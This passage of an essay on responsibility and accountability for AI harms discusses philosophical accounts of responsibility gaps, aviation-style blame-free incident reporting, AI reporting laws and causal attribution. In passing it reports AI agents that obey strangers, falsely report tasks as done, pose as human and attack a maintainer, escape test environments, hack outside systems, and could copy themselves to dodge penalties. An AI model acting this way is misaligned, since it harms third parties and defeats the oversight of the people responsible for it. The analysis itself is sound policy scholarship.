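Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies spread blame among many people long before they had AI. When an agency replaces caseworkers with software, discretion moves from an official the citizen can meet to programmers and data analysts, who often work for a private company. A law that forced the company to open its records would do much to close the public accountability gap, even if its models became no more predictable.

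The manager's case leaves much more room for blame than the crash does. The manager neglected a duty and could have learned of the harm by asking. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it. A company that chooses not to study how its product fails has no better excuse than one that studies the failures and ignores them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to care about the culpability gap. People who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may come to doubt that anyone can put wrongs right. Strict liability addresses much of the problem with incentives and compensation, at least where the developer can pay, but it doesn't establish whether anyone did wrong, which a victim may want to know.

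### Denying the gap, or accepting it

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people adapt to new technology, as they have before. The pharmacy's customer can demand an explanation, a regulator can order changes, and the chain can withdraw the assistant, all without proof that anyone foresaw the wrong answer. Tigard thinks people can even treat an AI system as responsible in a limited sense, by correcting it so that it learns from its mistakes.

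Tigard rejects the premise that responsibility always requires control and foresight. He is right that many useful responses to harm do not require them. But Matthias, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him, was asking about blame, and a flexible practice of demanding explanations doesn't settle whether the customer has anyone to blame. Tigard's argument shows that some responsibility remains, which is a weaker claim than the one he concludes with.

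In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted that some AI failures will be nobody's fault but denied that this is a moral problem. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when the engineers took all reasonable precautions. They argued that society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person it affects. If the makers keep failures within a tolerance set as low as is technically feasible, the remaining harms are, in their view, accidents.

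Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers can say what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute over AI is partly about whether anyone can set such a standard. The objection is strong for general-purpose agents, which can attempt almost any task on a computer, but weaker for a narrow system such as the pharmacy's assistant, whose owner can choose a maximum error rate and test the system against it.

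Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object to a related view, that failures below a tolerable level of risk are mere accidents. They argue that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than colleagues is no less to blame for a moral wrong. That is true of stealing from the till. But people do call a careful employee's honest slip an accident, and a machine's wrong answer looks more like the slip than the theft.

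### Blame for the decision to release

Another reply is that even if nobody is in control when the harm occurs, somebody decided to release a system whose behaviour they could not fully predict. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call such a decision a "moral gambit" in their work on autonomous weapons. Whoever knowingly takes the gamble accepts responsibility if it goes badly. Sparrow's commander would then be responsible for launching an aircraft that might attack people who were surrendering.

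On this reply, even if learning machines are unpredictable, that does not remove human control, because people still control whether to use them.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke answer that knowing about a risk does not make a person responsible for what follows. Travellers know they might be mugged on holiday, but nobody holds them responsible if it happens. The example is not a close match, because travellers risk only their own safety and a criminal does the harm, whereas a developer imposes the risk on other people and profits from it. Driving is a better example, and it supports the same objection. Every driver knows that driving might kill someone, but a careful driver who kills someone through bad luck is not to blame.

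A release is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable. Suppose customers who had only the leaflet in the box would make 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year. An assistant that makes 200 is then a large improvement, and the chain may be wrong not to offer it. If customers with only the leaflet would make just 50, the chain has exposed them to 150 more dangerous mistakes a year, perhaps to save on staff. It is to blame for that decision even though it could not have predicted which customers would suffer, and it would be to blame even in a year when, by luck, nobody was harmed.

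I think this reply works best in practice, because it gives an investigator a decision to examine, with a date and usually the name of the person who made it. It does not account for harms that follow from a reasonable decision to release a system.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would assign that remainder to users. In their theory, nobody may act freely in a society without recognising other people's right to do the same and accepting punishment for violating it. A machine can do neither, so it has no freedom of its own and acts on freedom lent by its user. Since the user accepts responsibility before the machine acts, there is no responsibility gap afterwards. They add that this would indirectly push companies to make safer machines. The theory explains why somebody should answer for every machine, but not why that should be the user. The bank's loan officer did not choose the scoring model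 and could not check it, and nobody treats that as a voluntary loan of the officer's freedom.

### Kiener: too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the real difficulty with an AI failure is that too many people are responsible. He defends what he calls strict moral answerability. On this view, a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

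His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to call the death unlucky and walk away. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, to hear how the driver tried to prevent it, and to have the driver acknowledge a part in it. The driver can escape blame by showing due care, but still has a duty to answer to the parents. Strict liability is harsher in that proof of care is no defence.

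Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who have reason to take their children to the beach today but can't have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who was trying not to hit anyone but did has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing in the driver's judgement.

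If Kiener is right, many people must answer for a self-driving car's crash. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, executives and the owner may all have contributed, and all had some duty to prevent crashes. Nobody can realistically question all of them, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Like Tigard, Kiener disputes the premise that responsibility requires control and foresight, but he specifies which form of responsibility survives without them. I think he succeeds in rebutting the conclusion that nobody is responsible, because most people share the judgement about the lorry driver and it does not depend on any theory of machines.

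Kiener is less convincing about blame. Critics can object that answerability is a poor substitute for blame, and that nobody is to blame for the crash. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is both absent and needed. Nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movement of the planets, because nobody needs to be responsible for it. He thinks a good system for making people answer would build trust and encourage care, so he doubts that blame would still be needed, except where the answers reveal a fault. But an engineer who expects at worst to give an explanation has less reason to be careful than one who might also lose a job. To amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, the system would also need liability rules or a forum that can impose consequences.

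Choosing whom to question is an easier problem. Kiener suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring it, which permits others to question them without injustice. The chief pharmacist who signs the safety case makes such a declaration, so questioning that pharmacist after a failure is no longer arbitrary, provided the pharmacist was free to refuse.

### Claims that accountability can be impossible

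Two studies from 2026 go further than Matthias and argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable. Nguyen and colleagues, who drew their 20 conditions from published papers and interviews, consider some harder to remove than others. A company in which no one is answerable for a model can quickly appoint someone. Commercial pressure to neglect accountability is harder to remove, because that would take new rules or incentives that powerful companies may resist. They consider other conditions impossible to remove under any arrangement, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. In those cases, governments can only shift the burden, for example by making people liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

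Those incurable conditions concern whether a machine can be responsible. They support the premise that it cannot, but not the conclusion that no person can be. Several of the other conditions are ordinary failings. One, which came up in the interviews but in none of the papers, is that people who build or run AI systems often don't know the standards that apply to them. In the OpenClaw incident, nobody could identify the operator for more than a week, while the agent presented itself online as a human coding specialist. That kept the maintainer from getting an answer, even though the agent had an operator all along.

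Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and give each member a share of responsibility for an outcome. A fair division must satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** Members get a share only if their actions affected the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability.** No member's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
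3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has a share above some minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The argument applies to feedback loops, in which people and AI agents react to each other. Each agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, found by multiplying how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability axiom, the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when *a* is above 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold called the "accountability horizon".

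In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a trading firm's smallest loop has three members, so the horizon is two-thirds. With *a* at 0.621, the shares can add up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all of the responsibility. If *a* rises to 0.70, they can reach only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and transparency cannot help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The theorem does not apply where people review an AI system's output and nothing flows back to it, because there is no loop.

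The foreseeability axiom is not plausible. Suppose a man fires a rifle into the air in a town, knowing there is a 1 in 100 chance of hurting someone, and the bullet injures a person asleep in bed. Under the axiom, he can bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility. But completeness requires the shares to add up to 100 per cent, and nobody else can take the other 99. The axioms therefore contradict each other even in a case with no AI and no feedback loop.

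The axiom wrongly treats the chance of a harm as a limit on someone's share of responsibility for it. What the rifleman could foresee matters to whether he was reckless, and a 1 per cent chance of shooting somebody is enough for that. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a legal principle that ties liability to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm, which for the rifleman is 100 per cent. The axiom instead uses the probability that the action would lead to harm, which was 1 per cent.

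Completeness is also doubtful because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so that the more one person bears, the less is left for the others. Kiener rejects this view, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argued that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If two people together push a car off a cliff, each can be responsible for the whole loss. The axiom also rules out blameless accidents by definition, although Simpson and Müller's collapsed bridge looks like one. Attributability is the most plausible of the four, and the contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

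The step that limits what members can foresee has a further problem. It concludes that a member must give the outcome a low probability. That does not follow, because the proof shows at most that the member's private knowledge provides little information about the outcome. If a machine fails nine times in ten almost whatever anyone does, a supervisor with no idea how it works can still put the chance of failure at 90 per cent.

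Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, though they say this checks only the model's internal consistency. Their model lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility. In their hospital example, the loop consists of one doctor and two AI systems, so a division that gives most of the responsibility to software could count as legitimate. Anyone who thinks machines can't be responsible will see a gap there, even though the example is far below the horizon.

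### Answering for an agent's instructions

People who direct AI agents can't approve every action without losing the benefit of using them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, declining meetings and passing on what needs attention. The agent might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or turn down so many meetings that a student loses contact with a supervisor. The group leader would have neither foreseen nor controlled the particular message.

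Baum and colleagues think the leader's control lies instead in the agent's instructions. Before the agent starts, the leader can write down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must ask. Afterwards, the leader can read the records and revise those instructions. Heads of research groups already have a duty to protect confidential work and look after students, and when they delegate to an agent, they carry out that duty by writing and revising its instructions. After a failure, others can ask whether the instructions covered what the role required and whether the leader kept them up to date. The leader must answer even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

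Kiener is one of the article's four authors, so it applies his theory and is not independent support for it. It does answer a practical question the theory left open, which is what people who direct agents should be ready to explain. On this view, the loss of control over individual actions, which is central to Matthias's argument, no longer settles whether anyone is responsible.

The approach works only if the agent follows its instructions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge evidence that current agents may obey strangers or report a task as finished when it is not. They conclude that if nobody can make an agent overseeable in a high-risk use, the duty is to postpone that use, and anyone who goes ahead deserves blame for the decision to release it. They also leave the developer and the deployer with duties of their own, which matters because ordinary customers may type one line to a shopping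 agent and have no way to test it. If the agent pays $9,000 on a $90 bill, the customer can fully account for their part by showing the instruction, while the company that runs the agent has much more to explain.

### Holding the AI itself accountable

Some proposals challenge the premise that a machine cannot be responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by four researchers at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A legislature could make an AI agent subject to lawsuits and penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

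The researchers model their proposal for AI agents on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An AI agent could be just as hard to trace to a person. It might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner's death. The researchers considered requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but concluded that this would fail in these cases. They suggest that agents might have to register and hold capital or insurance against the damage they cause. Courts could seize the money, cut off the agent's access to networks or shut it down.

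They hope that penalties would also deter agents, since an agent with property has something to lose. Deterrence is much less certain than compensation for victims. The threat of arresting a ship works because the owner wants the ship back, but an agent can copy itself and return under a new name, as dishonest traders do when they close an indebted company and open another. Nguyen and colleagues report that after the OpenClaw agent attacked the volunteer maintainer, it posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. The apology did not show that the agent had taken the criticism seriously.

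Registered capital could also protect owners at the expense of victims. The researchers compare it to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business and that capped the owner's liability. Suppose an agent with a $50,000 fund earns its owner $200,000 a year and then causes a loss of $1 million. If the owner's liability is limited to the fund, the victims recover 5 per cent of their loss and the owner keeps the profits. Owners would then have good reason to give their riskiest work to poorly funded agents.

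The objection is also moral, since treating an AI system as a legal person could obscure human responsibility. It is strongest when a responsible person can be identified, because a company could then blame the agent instead, much as Air Canada appeared to do with its chatbot.

This argument has less force when the agent's owner is dead or untraceable, because seizing the agent's money then excuses nobody. Legislators could allow for both situations by letting victims claim from the agent's fund while keeping every claim they have against its developer, deployer and owner. They could do that with a compulsory deposit, without calling the agent a person.

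## Investigation without blame

Somebody has to find out what happened before anyone can divide the blame for an AI failure, and the people who know most may have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer at the company that supplies the pharmacy's chat assistant notices that it doesn't recognise everyday names for medicines. If the engineer reports this, a manager will ask why nobody found it before launch, but if the engineer says nothing, there may be only a 1 in 50 chance that a customer gets hurt and somebody traces the cause. A company that punishes such mistakes gives the engineer a reason to stay silent, which leaves customers at risk.

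Punishment can also leave the cause of a failure in place. If the bank dismisses the loan officer who confirmed the wrong refusal, its managers will give the next officer the same quota and only a score to base decisions on. An officer is more likely to tell an investigator about these problems if they don't expect to lose their job for it.

Airlines learned the value of shared, blame-free reporting from a fatal crash in 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United had recently promised its pilots that they could report such incidents without punishment, so the crew reported it and the airline warned its other pilots. The warning never reached Trans World Airlines. Six weeks later one of its crews made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on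 board. In 1976 the US government set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that licenses them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

### How air-accident investigators separate learning from liability

International aviation rules separate investigating accidents from assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). Courts and regulators can still pursue blame and liability, but under the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency,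 they must do so in separate proceedings.

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative. A country that lost many citizens can send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the expert may visit the scene, see the facts that the lead country releases and receive the final report. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board also lets the airline and the manufacturer help, because their engineers know the aircraft, but it keeps out lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants. The lead country must publish its final report, within twelve months if possible.

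Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless an authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely damage to future investigations. American law forbids anyone to use the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports, which contain much of the evidence behind the Board's opinion on the cause.

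### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), written by a group of airlines, regulators and unions, recommends a "just culture", in which people can safely report their mistakes but know beforehand which conduct the organisation will punish. A no-blame rule, taken literally, would protect a pilot who flew drunk. The paper rejects a blanket amnesty because employees would not find it credible.

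The safety consultant David Marx developed a widely used approach that sorts conduct into three kinds. Suppose a pharmacy's staff read 500 of an AI assistant's conversations a week. One reads carefully but misses a dangerous answer. This is an honest error, and the manager should support the reader and find out whether the screen made the answer easy to miss. Another skims because everyone skims to meet the quota and nothing has gone wrong. Marx calls this at-risk behaviour, and the remedy is to coach the reader and change the quota. A third marks conversations as read without opening them, knowing that a customer could be hurt. This is reckless and deserves discipline, even if every answer that week was safe.

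Investigators often test these judgements by asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, punishing this person will achieve little. In the *Roadmap*'s foreword, the psychologist James Reason wrote that organisations using such methods judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, though he gave this as a general indication, without data. The figure also depends on who judges, since the manager who set the quota has an interest in calling the second reader reckless.

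### Does protection work?

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark. Danish air traffic staff feared prosecution and damage to their careers, so they had failed to report cases in which aircraft came too close together, according to *Eurocontrol*, a Flight International article on the European air traffic agency. In August 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, protected people from prosecution based on their own reports, and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose those reports.

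Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) compares the new system's first two years with the old system. Reports of operational incidents, which pilots had also filed under the old system, rose by more than 75 per cent. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 of them concerned air traffic control, including a type of incident that staff had not previously reported. Many described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and air traffic services acted on these reports.

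This is a before-and-after comparison, with no similar country that kept its old rules. The government also made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so some of the increase may have come from the new duty. But Dekker and Laursen found that reports rose sharply wherever a system became confidential, and fell or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who filed them. Changes in both directions are hard to explain unless fear affects whether people report.

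Evidence that protected reporting reduces harm is much weaker. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the best-led nursing teams to make the fewest medication errors, but found that they had the most recorded errors. She attributed this to nurses on those teams feeling able to talk about mistakes. A rise in reports may therefore mean that staff are more honest, that care is worse, or both. In 2009 Allen Hutchinson and colleagues found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates had better scores for safety culture, but they found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. Organisations need reports to learn from, but they also have to act on them, and few studies measure whether they do.

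### What AI developers have to report

AI law has adopted the duty to report but little of the protection. Only the first two duties below clearly apply today.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm to people, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2025 |
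| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | January 2027 |
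| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |

California defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to METR's (2026) comparison of these laws. The starting date for Article 73 is disputed. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the dates in the table, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the duty as applying to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. The bank's reading seems more natural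 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules that define a high-risk system.

The EU asks for much more detail than New York. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a New York report needs little beyond the date, a short plain description and why the event qualifies. Under the EU's code of practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must tell the AI Office about the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the response, and include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The developer must update the report every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident.

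These thresholds leave out many failures. The pharmacy customer's bleed would not have to be reported in California, because a wrong answer doesn't count as a loss of control and one injury doesn't count as a catastrophe. In the EU, the developer of the underlying model might have to report it within 15 days, if the model is among the most capable and the developer hears of the case. The thresholds can also exclude near misses. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold. Aviation reporting systems, by contrast, are meant to collect incidents in which nobody died.

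California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. The governor's office recommended expanding incident reporting in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

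The public sees very little of what developers report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU code requires developers to report to the AI Office but not to the public. Secrecy can encourage candour, and Denmark relied on it too, but the Danish authority published yearly analyses of what it had learned and done.

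The AI laws also depart from the aviation model by giving enforcers more access to reports. NASA collects pilots' reports because it can't punish the pilots, whereas the EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty two main aims, early warning and clear accountability for providers. The Commission has told developers of general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still open an investigation after reading one. California comes closer to separating the roles, since its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general seeks the penalties, but the office may pass reports on to other state agencies.

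### The missing federal duty

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, although carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving and makers of medical devices must report serious injuries. At the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, asked Congress to fill this gap. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted to require developers to disclose to third parties their incident logs and the share of computing power they spend on alignment and control research. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, asked for laws giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development.

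A duty to disclose logs would cover near misses that fall below the state thresholds. But Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Senator Chris Murphy also plan a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other people's systems. If Congress passed both measures without protecting staff, an engineer who logged a break-in might be giving prosecutors evidence. Air traffic controllers have faced a similar conflict. Eurocontrol (2022) describes growing concern among aviation professionals that courts and hostile press coverage were making people afraid to report.

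### What public databases can show

Anyone can already search for AI failures in public databases. Editors of the AI Incident Database compile cases, mostly from news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that developers that have signed the EU code must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

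Once a database proves that a kind of failure happens, a developer can no longer say that nobody had reason to expect it. But the database can't show how often the failure happens. If it lists 100 chatbot failures one year and 200 the next, while chatbot use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, assuming journalists noticed the same share of failures in both years. Aviation authorities can divide incidents by the number of flights, but no outsider has a comparable count for AI.

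News coverage is also skewed towards failures that somebody noticed. The bank's applicant may never learn of the mix-up, and the bank won't either unless the applicant complains. Even when a failure reaches the news, the reporter rarely has the logs needed to explain it.

### Who gets the protection

Critics of no-blame investigation worry that it will protect powerful companies better than the people who work for them. The AI laws give them some grounds. Denmark protects the air traffic controller or pilot who reports, whereas under SB 53 the company makes the report and is the main beneficiary of confidentiality. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in more than $500 million a year.

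Employees get less protection. METR explains that SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only California-based staff who assess or manage risk, though other staff in the state are protected if they report a breach of the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Whistleblower laws also differ in purpose from just culture, because they mainly protect people who expose someone else's wrongdoing. The pharmacy supplier's engineer needs protection when admitting their own mistake.

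A blame-free inquiry also does not control what prosecutors do afterwards. In Tempe, safety investigators traced the crash partly to Uber's management, but only the operator faced charges.

The best argument for immunity applies to individuals. A pilot who might lose a licence or go to prison can hide a mistake by saying nothing. A company needs many people to keep quiet, and the state can demand its records and fine it for withholding them. The company also profits from the system. Companies do respond to legal risk, sometimes by having lawyers tell staff not to put things in writing. That may justify keeping a company's own analysis of an accident out of court, but not releasing the company from paying victims.

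### Public blame as a signal

Another objection is that blame is useful. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible, and that blaming it can shield the executives and engineers who made the decisions. But they think institutions should study public blame as a sign of what went wrong.

Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint. When people say they don't know how the system reached its result, the problem may be a lack of transparency. When people say the system overruled them or left them no way to intervene, the deployer may have given it too much authority. When people call the result unacceptable however it came about, those in charge need to reconsider the standards that govern the system's use as well as the software. The bank's loan officer might make the second complaint, which would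 point an investigator to the quota and the missing records.

Their main example shows both the value of the idea and a weakness in it. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they said had wrongly denied care after hospital stays. They alleged that the company knew 90 per cent of the algorithm's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that people made the decisions. The lawsuit brought a possible fault to public attention, but the 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Even if patients appealed 100 of 10,000 denials and won 90 of those appeals, nobody would know how many of the other 9,900 denials were wrong.

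Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece that builds on earlier research, and they leave others to find out whether the kinds of blame match what investigators or courts later establish. People can also misread a cause, as when early accounts of Three Mile Island blamed the operators. Public anger is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, but it can't replace the findings.

### Protected investigation alongside liability

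In aviation, victims can get both an explanation and compensation. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, an airline must pay proven damages of up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, whether or not it was careless. Safety investigators examine the same crash under Annex 13. The family doesn't have to prove fault to receive that money, so it has less need for what a pilot told the investigators in confidence.

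The University of Michigan's health system took a similar approach in 2001, when it began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where its own review found that care had been poor. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits after the programme was fully in place. This was another before-and-after study in a single organisation, and lawsuits were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Still, it suggests that a hospital can admit mistakes and pay for them without causing a large rise in claims.

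For AI, legislators could give both the investigator and the court the system's logs, test results and version history, and keep confidential only staff statements to the investigator and the resulting analysis. They could withdraw this protection from anyone who acted recklessly or destroyed records. Existing EU law doesn't clearly distinguish between the records and the analysis. Under the new product liability rules, courts might be able to demand the root cause analysis that a developer wrote for the AI Office. A developer that expects a claimant to read that analysis will have its lawyers edit it first.

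Confidentiality would sometimes deprive a victim of important evidence. Suppose the engineer tells an investigator that, in an unrecorded conversation, the chief pharmacist dismissed a warning about everyday medicine names. The injured customer could not use that statement and might fail to prove negligence. Under strict liability the customer could still win, because the logs would show the assistant's output.

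## Whether the cause of a failure can be traced

Anyone who wants to hold a developer, deployer or user at fault has to connect the harm to something that party did or failed to do. A log can be used to prove that the pharmacy's assistant told a customer on warfarin to take aspirin, but not that the answer caused the customer's bleed or that better testing would have prevented it. Even under strict liability, the victim has to establish a causal link, although the EU's new rules let courts presume one in some cases.

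### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The assistant's answer meets the test if the customer would not otherwise have taken aspirin, and would not have bled without it. The test also covers omissions, so the chain's failure to test the assistant on everyday names for medicines caused the bleed if doing so would have exposed the fault and led the chain to fix it.

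The but-for test gives strange results when there was more than enough to cause the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so under the test none of them caused the victory. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so the test implies that Suzy's throw didn't break it. If two companies each made a mistake that was enough by itself to injure a customer, each could exploit this by truthfully saying that the customer would have been hurt anyway.

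When several wrongdoers contribute to a harm that would have happened in any event, English courts can hold a party liable for making a "material contribution" to it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce saw no reason why courts could not apply this doctrine to AI where the but-for test is impractical.

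Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* mentions the Fairchild exception, from a 2002 case about asbestos. Workers with a fatal cancer had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords let them claim against any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk.

AI could produce similar cases, because statistics may show that a system injures people without showing which people. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If the neighbour catches one, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the spray. Similarly, if 2 in every 1,000 customers on warfarin would have a serious bleed in a given month anyway, and following the assistant's advice raises this to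 3, there is a one in three chance that the advice caused any particular customer's bleed. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, so all three customers could lose, even though the advice injured one of them.

### Chockler and Halpern's score

Chockler and Halpern, both computer scientists, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They count a factor as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. (Further conditions rule out Billy's throw.) Its degree of responsibility is

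1/(1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining six could decide the election, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

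The same formula applies to failed safeguards. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's assistant adds a filter to block dangerous answers, and the chain has a pharmacist review every answer before the customer sees it. Both miss the answer about aspirin. If catching it at either step would have prevented the harm, each failure was decisive, so the developer and the chain each score 1.

Now suppose the filter only flags doubtful answers and the pharmacist reviews only flagged ones, so both safeguards have to work to stop the harm. The filter fails to flag the answer, and the pharmacist is neglecting the queue that day. Repairing one failure would not have prevented the harm without repairing the other, so *k* is 1 and each party scores 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds the same pattern in a forest fire, where lightning and an arsonist's match score 1 each if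 the fire needed both and 1/2 each if either was enough.

Each party's score measures how close its failure came to being decisive, so the scores fall when each failure was enough to cause the harm by itself. This may seem odd, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

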